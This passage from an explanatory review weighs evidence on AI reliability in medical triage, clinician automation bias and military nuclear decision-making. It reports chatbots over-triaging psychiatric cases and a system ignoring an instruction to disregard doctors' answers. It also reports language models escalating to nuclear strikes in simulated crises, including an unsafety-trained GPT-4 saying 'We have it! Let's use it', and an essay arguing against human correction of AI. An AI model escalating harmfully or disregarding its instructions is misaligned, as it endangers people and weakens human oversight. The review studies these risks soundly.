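Ramaswamy and colleagues also say that the banner appeared more reliably for patients who had no method of suicide in mind than for those who did. This claim is much less secure. Among patients with active suicidal thoughts, they counted the banner in 23 of 96 responses when the patient had no method in mind and 16 of 96 when the patient had one, and all 23 came from a single scenario.

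OpenAI told Pulse Today, a news site for British doctors, that the study didn't reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health and that the company keeps updating the model. The first point is fair, because the prompt told the chatbot to choose a letter even if it would normally ask questions. In 60% of the replication's prose answers, the advice depended on something the patient had yet to check or report. But neither team let the patient reply. Real patients may also leave out important symptoms, so trials with people are needed to show whether conversation helps.

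Later models still miss some urgent cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested models on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 rated 4 of 50 high-risk cases as less urgent than they were, Gemini 3.5 Flash did so for 8, and Grok 4.1 for 11.

### Psychiatric emergencies

Psychiatric cases are harder in one respect, because a blood test can rarely settle how urgent they are. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, tested the chatbots on 112 cases, from routine to emergency. The chatbots rated 23 of 415 emergency messages (5.5%) as less urgent than they were. Because the cases were few and related, the uncertainty range is wide, from about 2% to 16%.

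The chatbots achieved this partly by raising the alarm too often. Of their 786 errors, 97% overstated the urgency of the case, and they correctly placed only 20% of the patients who needed to be seen within a week. A chatbot that sent everyone to the emergency department would miss no emergencies, but it would overcrowd the department, and people might stop believing it. The messages were also unusually detailed. They typically ran to more than 500 words and were meant to contain every fact needed for the decision, which a person in crisis may not provide.

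The chatbots gave no useful warning of their mistakes. They rated their confidence as high in 96% of their answers, including all 23 missed emergencies. In many of those 23, the chatbot identified that the patient was deteriorating badly but gave a less urgent answer because a classic sign, such as active suicidal intent, was absent.

### Which older criticisms still hold

The claim that AI can't do simple reasoning doesn't hold for newer models. In *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-6.2 Astra passed the 16-answer standard in 98% of the groups on mathematics and rule-following, which include arithmetic, sorting lists and rearranging letters. People did worst on logical deduction, where the models were almost always right.

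This depends on giving the model time to reason. When Kelly and colleagues switched Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low effort, its score on those groups fell from 97.5% to 55%. People who choose a faster setting to save time or money may therefore still see some of the old failures.

Models also still sometimes answer the famous version of a riddle and overlook a changed detail, or accept a false premise. Such cases made up 8% of wrong answers, while 73% came from misreading pictures, often by miscounting objects or misjudging a position. Extra reasoning barely reduced these picture errors. Marcus's example of a program that reads medical images well but makes mistakes when there is dirt on the slide holds up better today than his examples of poor reasoning, although these questions used ordinary pictures and diagrams, not medical scans.

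Models can give different answers to the same question, though GPT-6.2 Astra rarely does so on short, easy questions. No comparable result exists for agents doing long tasks, because Rabanser and colleagues tested nothing newer than GPT-5.5 and its contemporaries. Even the best models still fail unexpectedly when a question changes slightly.

How often AI systems signal that they might be wrong varies by developer. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues found that when OpenAI's models failed a question, they expressed doubt or offered an alternative only 7% of the time, compared with 14% for Google's models and 39% for Anthropic's. Even the 39% rate may not help users much, because the study didn't measure how often the models hedged when they were right.

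All these criticisms apply more strongly to small, cheap models. GPT-6 Luna, from the same company as GPT-6.2 Astra, got 75% of single answers right but met the 16-answer standard in only 26% of groups. Someone using a chatbot inside another product may be unable to tell which kind of model is answering.

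## Trials with doctors and patients who use chatbots

Chatbots have passed medical licensing exams, but reliability critics say this doesn't show they are ready to care for patients. An exam question already contains the symptoms and test results needed to answer it. In a real visit, someone has to get those facts from the patient, and someone has to understand the advice and act on it. A researcher who helped develop a test that follows a case through the whole clinical workflow told Medical Economics that many evaluations "overstate readiness by focusing on narrow benchmarks and final answers".

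Trials with people can test this objection. They can also measure appropriate reliance, or how well users tell right advice from wrong.

### What patients leave out, and what they ignore

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine having the symptoms described in written scenarios. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five actions, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had in mind. Three groups used chatbots, one based on GPT-4o, one on Llama 3 and one on Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

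When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group would have done so.

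Part of the loss happened before the chatbots gave any advice. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, probably because users hadn't told them enough. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts and found that 16 began with a message that left out important facts. Users added more symptoms later in only seven of those.

The rest of the loss came after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition, when around half of users left it out of their final answer. The choice was not easy, since the chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation and only 34% of the suggestions were correct. Of the conditions users listed, 39% were correct, which is little better than picking from the suggestions at random.

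The chatbots were also inconsistent. Two users sent very similar descriptions of the symptoms of bleeding around the brain. One got the right advice, to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Exam scores would not have predicted these results. The models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about illnesses for which their users scored below 20% in the trial. Bean and colleagues also tested the chatbots with a language model playing the patient, which is cheaper than recruiting people. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, but they did well on different scenarios than real people did.

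The trial is limited because it took place in late 2024, with models that are now old, and nobody taking part was ill or frightened. Newer models know more medicine, but that wouldn't help much if the user never mentions the key symptom. They would also have to be better at asking for it, and this trial can't show whether they are. No group in the trial consulted a doctor, so it compares chatbots only with search engines. BJGP Life, a site for British family doctors, nevertheless wrote that the result would relieve any doctors who feared for their jobs.

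These results support the objection about exams more than the claim that people trust machines too much. There were some signs of overtrust, such as a participant who explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". But many more people had a correct suggestion on their screen and didn't use it.

### Doctors who get wrong advice

Doctors should find it easier than patients to spot bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial that tested this with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

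The doctors given flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given error-free advice scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Using the advice was optional, but about 70% of participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician.

This is good evidence that even trained doctors are susceptible to wrong advice. It doesn't show how often such advice does harm, because the researchers chose the error rate. If the doctors did equally well on the three cases without errors, a 14-point average loss means they lost about 28 points on each case with an error. If only 5% of cases had errors, the same loss per error would lower the average by 1.4 points, though the drop could be larger because doctors who rarely see an error may check less carefully.

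The trial also had no group without AI, so it can't show that the flawed advice was worse than no advice. In an earlier trial with AI-trained doctors in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, doctors who could consult a language model scored 71.4%, and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. The cases in the two trials may not have been equally hard, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Still, the doctors whose AI was wrong half the time may have done better than they would have without it.

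Experience gives doctors some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

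Other experiments have found much smaller effects. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI. The AI improved their estimates overall, but wrong advice overturned a correct judgment about 7% of the time. A time limit didn't make this happen more often, but it made the resulting errors larger.

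Warnings about specific cases may help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors trained to use AI received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three of six cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on the average of ratings from three language models from different families. That group scored 7.6 points higher, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9. The traffic light may work less well on natural errors, because models from different companies make some of the same mistakes. Researchers inserted the errors in this trial by hand, so the three models were not especially likely to share them.

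### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Another common safeguard is to show the sources behind an answer so that the doctor can check them. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with CORA, a system that searches medical texts and cites the passages it used. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, which gave 736 decisions. They first answered each question alone. Then they saw CORA's answer and the cited passages, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and kept or changed their own answer.

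Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong.

An average like this can hide how doctors treat good and bad advice, so Chanda and colleagues used two measures of appropriate reliance:

- Relative AI reliance counts only decisions where the doctor started out wrong and the AI was right. It is the share in which the doctor switched to the AI's answer. Here it was 110 of 171, or 64.3%.
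- Relative self-reliance counts only decisions where the doctor started out right and the AI was wrong. It is the share in which the doctor kept the right answer. Here it was 31 of 48, or 64.6%.

A perfect judge of advice would score 100% on both measures, while someone who always obeyed the machine would score 100% on the first and zero on the second. The doctors' scores were far from both patterns, which is why Chanda and colleagues say the doctors did not defer blindly.

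But the doctors' behavior depended heavily on whether they thought a citation supported CORA's answer.

| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: doctor switched | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong: doctor held firm | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Trusting the citations was reasonable most of the time. On questions that three doctors rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them judged that a citation supported its answer, and 65.8% of the time when they didn't. But a passage can be about the right disease and drug without showing that the answer is correct. Suppose an AI recommends doxycycline for a pregnant woman with rosacea and cites a guideline that lists the drug as a rosacea treatment. The passage is genuine and relevant, but it doesn't address pregnancy, when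 doctors normally avoid the drug. A doctor who reads it may still feel that the answer has been checked.

The 34.8% figure comes from only 23 decisions, and its uncertainty range is 17% to 53%. The doctors also rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer. Doctors already persuaded by the answer may have been more likely to think the passages supported it, in which case the citation didn't change their minds. An experiment that randomly assigned good and bad citations could settle this.

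The trial also helps to explain why published rates of automation bias vary so much. Doctors changed 17 right answers to wrong ones after CORA gave wrong advice. (The published counts imply that the other six changes from right to wrong came on questions where CORA was right.) Those 17 are 35% of the 48 cases in which a doctor started with the right answer and CORA gave wrong advice, but only 3% of the 521 answers that the doctors had right at the start. Anyone comparing studies has to check which rate each one reports.

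### Whether the doctor should have the last word

The counts from the CORA trial also show what would have happened under other rules for whose answer to use.

| Answer used | Correct, out of 736 |
|---|---|
| The doctor's first answer | 521 (70.8%) |
| The doctor's final answer | 608 (82.6%) |
| CORA's answer every time | 644 (87.5%) |
| The right answer whenever either had it | 692 (94.0%) |

The doctors would have done better to copy CORA every time. They stopped 31 of its errors, but they also rejected 61 of its correct answers and kept their own wrong ones. In this trial, the doctors lost many more right answers by trusting CORA too little than the 17 they lost by trusting it too much.

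Other trials have found a similar pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 US physicians up to six difficult written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those with only conventional resources, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, but it went through the cases only three times, and its lead over the doctors without access to it could be anywhere from 2 to 30 points.

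Changing how doctors and the AI worked together closed most of the gap between assisted doctors and the AI alone. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested 70 clinicians on the same cases with the same scoring. Their customized version of GPT-4 analyzed each case, then compared its analysis with the doctor's and pointed out where they disagreed. Doctors averaged 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they got the AI's opinion after forming their own, and 85% when they got it first. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from the assisted doctors' scores.

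When the customized system gave the second opinion, doctors' scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases but fell in 8%. The system also seemed to copy the doctors, even though it was instructed to ignore what they had written. In a sample of cases where it saw the doctor's answers first, its list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it went first. Doctors are therefore more likely to get an independent second opinion if they ask for it before sharing their own.

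Some people conclude that doctors should stop checking AI on certain tasks. Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026), in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, argue that having people correct AI's errors "is likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance". They rely partly on a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments in medicine and other fields, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). The analysis found that combining people and AI improved results where people were better than the AI, but where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone.

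John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, disagreed. He said in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that "physicians have to be in the loop", and doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. Both sides have a stake in the debate. The association represents doctors, and one of the essay's four authors runs an AI health company and another has invested in that company and in OpenAI.

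The evidence for leaving doctors out is weaker than these scores suggest, because the "AI alone" label is misleading. In Goh's trial, a human had already examined the patient and written up the case, and a physician on the research team pasted it into the chatbot with a carefully developed prompt. An AI that replaced the doctor would have to deal with the patient directly, and Bean and colleagues found that patients with a chatbot did no better than patients with a search engine. Emanuel and his co-authors can reply that newer systems are good interviewers. In 159 simulated consultations, physicians judged that Google's AMIE drew out the patient's complaints well 97% of the time, compared with 50% for human doctors, but these results may not carry over to real patients.

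People sometimes improve on an AI's results. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with a language model made more accurate diagnoses than either the students or the model alone. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* summarizes another trial, in which 92 physicians made decisions about managing patients. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher but took about two minutes longer per case. *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that in recent meta-analyses, assisted clinicians did better on average than unassisted ones, though the effects varied widely and the studies had a substantial risk of bias.

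As in the weld example, these scores count all errors about equally. The doctors' review in the CORA trial would still have been worthwhile if the 31 errors they stopped were the dangerous ones, but none of the trials measured this.

### Real patients in Kenya

Written cases can't show whether patients recover. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi in under three months of 2025. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma in medicine, provide most of the care there. The researchers randomly assigned 52 of them to use an assistant based on GPT-4o and 51 to work without it. The assistant read their notes during the consultation and showed a red alert if it detected a serious problem.

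Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with AI, with an uncertainty range from 0.55 to 1.08. The adjusted result favors AI while the raw percentages do not, probably because the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients saw an officer with AI and only 24 saw one without. If such a clinic has sicker patients, the raw figures make the AI look worse than it is. The uncertainty range includes 1, which would mean no effect. The researchers estimate that the true effect of AI lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

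The trial recorded 27 hospitalizations and six deaths, and independent reviewers blamed none of them on the AI. This is reassuring but doesn't prove the assistant is safe, because the trial was too small to detect rare harms. Agweyu and colleagues cite calculations that detecting modest differences in such events would take more than 100,000 patients.

The clinical officers' usual mistake was probably to ignore good advice from the assistant rather than to trust it too much. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. The officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases and partly in 57%, and the panel considered 72% of their decisions about whether to follow it unjustified.

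Another trial in real care, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, found no sign that doctors copied the chatbot. Researchers tried to tell from doctors' notes which doctors had received a chatbot's assessment of the patient, and did barely better than chance. This is evidence against automation bias, but the result would be the same if the doctors had ignored the chatbot.

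### Why written cases and routine care give different answers

Researchers choose hard cases because easy ones wouldn't show differences between doctors. Goh and colleagues left out cases with only a few plausible diagnoses. In the Kenyan clinics, by contrast, 98% of patients avoided treatment failure even without AI, so the assistant had little room to improve outcomes. Most of these patients had infections or fevers, which often clear up even if the diagnosis is imperfect.

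The trials also measured different things. In Kenya, the odds that a clinician's notes recorded an appropriate diagnosis or treatment plan were about 1.7 times higher in the AI group, which resembles the gains in trials with written cases. But better notes didn't clearly lead to fewer treatment failures. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, the physician Sumant Ranji uses this result to argue against Emanuel's essay. He points out that hospitals spent decades learning that improving what they could easily measure didn't always improve care.

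Suppose an assistant corrects the diagnosis of 50 patients in every 1,000. If 40 of them would have recovered anyway and five don't take the new medicine, only five benefit. Similarly, many patients will recover despite a wrong diagnosis from the assistant. A trial with written cases would count all 50 corrections and every mistake.

Planted errors also exaggerate the danger, because they make the advice wrong far more often than in normal use. But written cases make AI look safer, because the facts are complete and no other patients are waiting. Rosbach found that a time limit made errors larger, which suggests that a busy clinic could be worse than a quiet experiment.

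None of these trials lasted long enough to test whether clinicians become complacent or lose their skills over years of using AI. Medical Economics reports that researchers have seen signs of lost skill in doctors who used AI during colonoscopies. To detect such a loss in the Kenyan clinics, researchers would have to follow the same officers for years and occasionally test them without the assistant.

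## Wargames and experiments on AI advice in military and nuclear decisions

Military decisions often leave less time to check a machine's advice than medical ones do, and a missile strike is irreversible. Some reliability critics therefore want to keep generative AI away from weapons altogether. Nobody can test such systems in a real nuclear crisis, so most of the evidence comes from simulated crises and from experiments with volunteers.

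### Cummings's case for a ban

In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, a 2025 machine-learning conference paper, Cummings argues that governments should bar generative AI from controlling, directing or guiding any weapon. The ban would last until researchers can predict hallucinations and developers have physical ranges for testing their systems. She thinks that nobody can eliminate hallucinations, but that engineers could guard against those they can predict. For example, if they knew that shadows in tunnels made a car's cameras detect objects that weren't there, they could fit brighter headlights.

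Cummings distinguishes four levels of reasoning, and each level builds on the ones below it:

- Skill: keeping a drone stable in the air, as an autopilot does.
- Rule: following stored procedures, such as staying inside a set area and taking photographs.
- Knowledge: making a sensible plan when no rule fits. In 2023 a Russian jet dumped fuel on a US drone and damaged its propeller. The drone had no rule for this, and signal delays kept its remote operators from stepping in.
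- Expertise: judging a case with many unknowns and no obvious answer. In the 1991 Gulf War, US forces bombed an Iraqi plant that had a sign in English calling it a baby milk factory. They said it made biological weapons, and people still argue about whether it was a legitimate target.

Conventional software already handles skills and rules well. Cummings says no drone can yet manage the upper two levels, where uncertainty is greatest, and that hallucinations only add to it. She worries that developers will treat a language model as a ready-made brain because it writes as if it had expertise.

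She also plots AI systems on a chart. The vertical axis shows how likely a system is to kill or badly injure someone if it fails, and the horizontal axis shows how nondeterministic it is, meaning how much its output can vary for the same input. A robot vacuum cleaner is near the bottom even if it moves at random, because it can hardly hurt anyone. Generative AI in weapons is in the top right corner, just above self-driving cars.

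The horizontal axis is a poor measure of unreliability because a deterministic system also repeats its mistakes. On the chart, an image classifier that always mistook a truck for a tank would look safer than one that identified the truck correctly nine times out of ten.

Much of the evidence is also out of date. Cummings cites studies in which GPT-4 produced a successful plan in about 12% of attempts and hallucinated in 58% of legal analyses. Her claim that generative AI can't reliably plan or do mathematics no longer holds for the best models.

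The case for a ban requires only the premise that nobody can tell when a system will fail. Tests by Kelly and colleagues support that premise even for the best models of late 2026. Most of the errors in those tests came from misreading images, which is worrying in a system that has to identify targets.

If an AI system misidentified targets far less often than soldiers do, banning it could lead to more deaths, even if nobody could foresee its remaining mistakes. Cummings doesn't compare AI's error rates with those of human weapons crews. But she argues that human supervision can't make up for a system's unreliability, because operators who face many false reports under time pressure become overloaded and start accepting whatever the machine recommends.

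She also acknowledges the objection that these systems mature only through real-world use. Until self-driving cars were on the road, nobody knew how often they would brake for objects that don't exist. Her answer is the test ranges, but they would be expensive and couldn't reproduce everything an enemy might do.

### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026), a professor of strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play against one another as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

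On every turn, both leaders announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. Neither could see the other's choice in advance. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centers. Payne assigned each option a value between −95 and 1,000 but gave the models only the descriptions.

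The side that chose the more forceful action usually gained territory, and a big enough lead won the game. Any nuclear action, even a verbal warning, had a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally escalating by one to three steps. Twelve of the games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns.

No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four that it played against other models. With a deadline, it became much more aggressive and won six of eight. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and twice an accident turned a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2 into all-out war.

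### Checking the 95% figure

The best-known result, reported in King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, is that the models used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. In *Code Red for Humanity?*, Marcus (2026) repeated the figure from a news report as evidence that generative AI can't be trusted with weapons.

Payne's paper gives 95% first as the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons, and later as the share with "tactical nuclear use", meaning nuclear strikes on military targets. Both could be correct, since 95% is 20 games out of 21. The one game without tactical use was GPT-5.2's against itself, in which neither side went beyond signals in 40 turns.

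But Payne's definition of tactical use is any action with a value of 450 or more, and that includes two threats.

| Value | Action | Does a nuclear weapon hit the enemy? |
|---|---|---|
| 350 | Threaten the opponent's forces | No |
| 450 | Strike a military target | Yes |
| 575 | Attack a military base in the enemy's homeland | Yes |
| 725 | Launch several tactical strikes | Yes |
| 850 | Threaten major cities and demand surrender | No |
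| 950 | Prepare a strategic strike and give a last warning | No |
| 1,000 | Attack the capital and population centers | Yes |

A leader who only threatened to destroy cities would therefore count as having used a tactical nuclear weapon. Payne reports three cases in which a side made one of these higher threats before anyone had crossed the nuclear threshold. If those cases came from three separate games, and nobody used a nuclear weapon later in any of them, the true figure would be 17 of 21 games, or 81%.

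Accidents may also have raised the count. Payne's totals for all-out war include GPT-5.2's two accidents, so the totals for tactical use probably also include accidents that turned a threat into a strike. The paper supports only the claim that at least one side reached level 450 in 95% of games, perhaps sometimes just by making a threat or by accident.

The figure also counts games rather than decisions. Payne lists 28 choices at level 450 or above that were followed by another turn, so the opponent's response could be observed. Even if both sides had made another such choice on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70 out of 658 choices, or 11%.

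### From the game to a real crisis

Payne's rules and prompts both encouraged escalation. Under the rules, the more forceful side gained territory, and civilian deaths did not affect the score. In the scenario where Gemini chose all-out war, it had been told that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate" and that failure to act first meant certain destruction. Its choice may reflect that prompt more than how it would advise a real government.

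The briefing didn't fully determine how the models behaved, however. Claude got the same scenario, noted that the intelligence was uncertain and began by pulling its forces back. GPT-5.2's behavior changed under deadlines, so a buyer who tested it without one would have thought it safe. But most of the scenarios with deadlines also had higher stakes, and Payne acknowledges that the experiment can't fully separate the two effects.

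Earlier simulations that didn't reward escalation in this way produced much less nuclear use. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), eight copies of a model each ran a fictional nation for 14 simulated days. The models chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear strikes, and weren't told they were in a simulation. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. For GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, nuclear strikes made up about 0.1% to 0.2% of actions.

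The rate was about 7% for a version of GPT-4 without the later training that makes models safer and better at following instructions. Its explanation for one strike included the words "We have it! Let's use it." Rivera and colleagues note that nobody deploys this version, but that users can remove safety training from some models. They found sudden, unpredictable escalation in all five models, even when the simulation began without a conflict.

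In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study from a Washington think tank and the company Scale AI, eight newer models chose nuclear use in less than 2% of their answers about crises. This conflicts with Payne's result less than it seems to, because the average game in Payne's tournament had about 31 choices. If a model had a 2% chance of using a nuclear weapon at each choice, the chance of at least one use in a game would be 1 − 0.98^31, or about 47%.

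None of these three studies had people play the same game, so they can't show whether AI is more dangerous than a human leader. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared AI models with 214 national security experts, who played in 48 teams, in a fictional crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 did so for 10 actions and GPT-4o for 9. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, but not on every action.

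The models were also poor at imitating people. Telling them that the players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to their choices. The researchers told some teams of experts that a new AI weapon was highly accurate and others that it wasn't, but found no effect on the teams' choices. With only 48 teams, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

Payne says in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos". The concern is that models already advise the people who make strategy. It therefore matters both how often a model recommends a nuclear strike and whether it gives the same advice when asked the same question again.

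Jensen and colleagues tested whether AI models answer consistently by asking each question five times with the options in a different order. Their 76 crisis scenarios offered five responses, from no escalation to nuclear use. All five answers matched on only 43% of the prompts. On 24%, a model chose a nuclear threat or strike at least once and a non-nuclear response at least once. Two officers who asked it the same question could therefore get very different advice.

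Some of this variation is less alarming than it sounds, because the questions had no correct answer and experts might disagree about them too. The researchers also used a setting that leaves some randomness in the answers. Reducing that randomness would make the advice more consistent without improving it. Gemini gave the most consistent answers about crises but also chose nuclear use most often, at 1.9%.

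All this weakens Marcus's use of the 95% figure. Payne's models mostly understood the rules and pursued victory, sometimes with great skill, so their nuclear strikes weren't hallucinations. Inconsistent answers to the same question are better evidence for the claim that AI is too unreliable to advise on war.

### Civilians and cadets with an AI adviser

Bad advice does harm only if someone follows it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested whether people follow AI advice, using 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants saw an aircraft for a few seconds and decided from the shape of its wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. Most then received a recommendation from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

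People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this overtrust leveled off among those with the most knowledge and experience. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their own competence. But only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered the factual questions about AI correctly, so the study provides little evidence about real experts.

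In a follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), future officers did better on the same task. The study compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the original sample who were of similar age and had also attended university. The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the civilians. The civilians followed wrong AI advice in 9% of the easier rounds. That percentage appears to be out of all the easier rounds, including those where the advice was right, so the rate when the advice was wrong may have been about twice as high.

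Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference, though they say they can't prove it. Another explanation is that the cadets were better at recognizing aircraft. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, they got 77% right and the civilians got 52%. With only two possible answers, 52% is hardly better than guessing, so the civilians had good reason to listen to advice.

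The cadets also changed their answers more often when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5% of cases) than when they read that it was still being tested (4.6%). The researchers had made both systems' advice wrong equally often, so the descriptions gave no indication of which was more accurate. Giving more weight to a tested system's advice is sensible if the description is accurate, but an army that trains its officers to do so has to make sure that the tests are good.

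People can die when crews trust an automated system too much or too little. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which errors by Patriot air-defence systems, and crews' habit of relying on the automatic settings, contributed to three deaths. In 1988, the crew of the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification.

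None of the experiments in this section tested experienced officers in a real command post, where they might use the same system for months. Armies could collect this evidence themselves, but Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* reported in March 2026 that there was little evidence that the Pentagon was monitoring how AI tools affect their users.

### How AI could influence a nuclear decision without making it

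Even if only a president can order a launch, AI could affect what the president believes and which choices are on the table:

- Warning: software decides whether a flash in a satellite image is a missile launch.
- Intelligence: a model summarizes thousands of reports and leaves out the one showing that enemy troops are on a routine exercise.
- Options: a model drafts a list of possible responses but doesn't include calling the other government.
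- Planning: a model helps to prepare strike plans months ahead, and nobody notices a mistaken assumption until a crisis.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, was responsible for telling his superiors whether an attack was under way, but had no authority to launch anything himself. He correctly reported a false alarm. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the satellites' sensors.

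Petrov had reasons to doubt the computer. He expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, not five, and ground radar showed nothing. He also knew the satellite system was new. Critics fear that AI would make such checks harder if it combined satellite images, radar and intelligence into one confident assessment. An officer who saw only that assessment might not know that the radar data contradicted it.

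Even a very accurate warning system needs independent checks. Suppose a system never misses an attack and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once every 27 years. If a real attack comes on one day in a million, a million days would include about 100 false alarms and one real one. The system would be right on more than 99.9% of days, yet about 99% of its alarms would be false. Most officers who had to judge an alarm would never have seen a false one before.

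The 1983 system was conventional software, so a ban on generative AI wouldn't have prevented the alarm. Better AI might have recognized the reflections. But they came from an unusual alignment of the sun, the clouds and a satellite, and a system that learns from examples is least dependable in situations its examples don't cover. It could learn from many test launches, but nobody has data from a real nuclear missile attack.

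Petrov's decision is also weak evidence that a human in the loop is enough to catch a false alarm, because it is a single case of one officer making the right choice. A colleague who trusted the computer more, or who had orders to pass on every alarm, might have reported an attack.

### What governments have promised

In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. By August 2026, according to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, had made some form of this commitment. Countries have no reliable way to check these declarations against the software in a rival's command system.

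In its defence act for the 2025 fiscal year, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires deliberate human action. The act attaches no penalty to this policy. A bill introduced in 2023 would have gone further by banning the use of federal money for nuclear launches without meaningful human control, but it did not pass.

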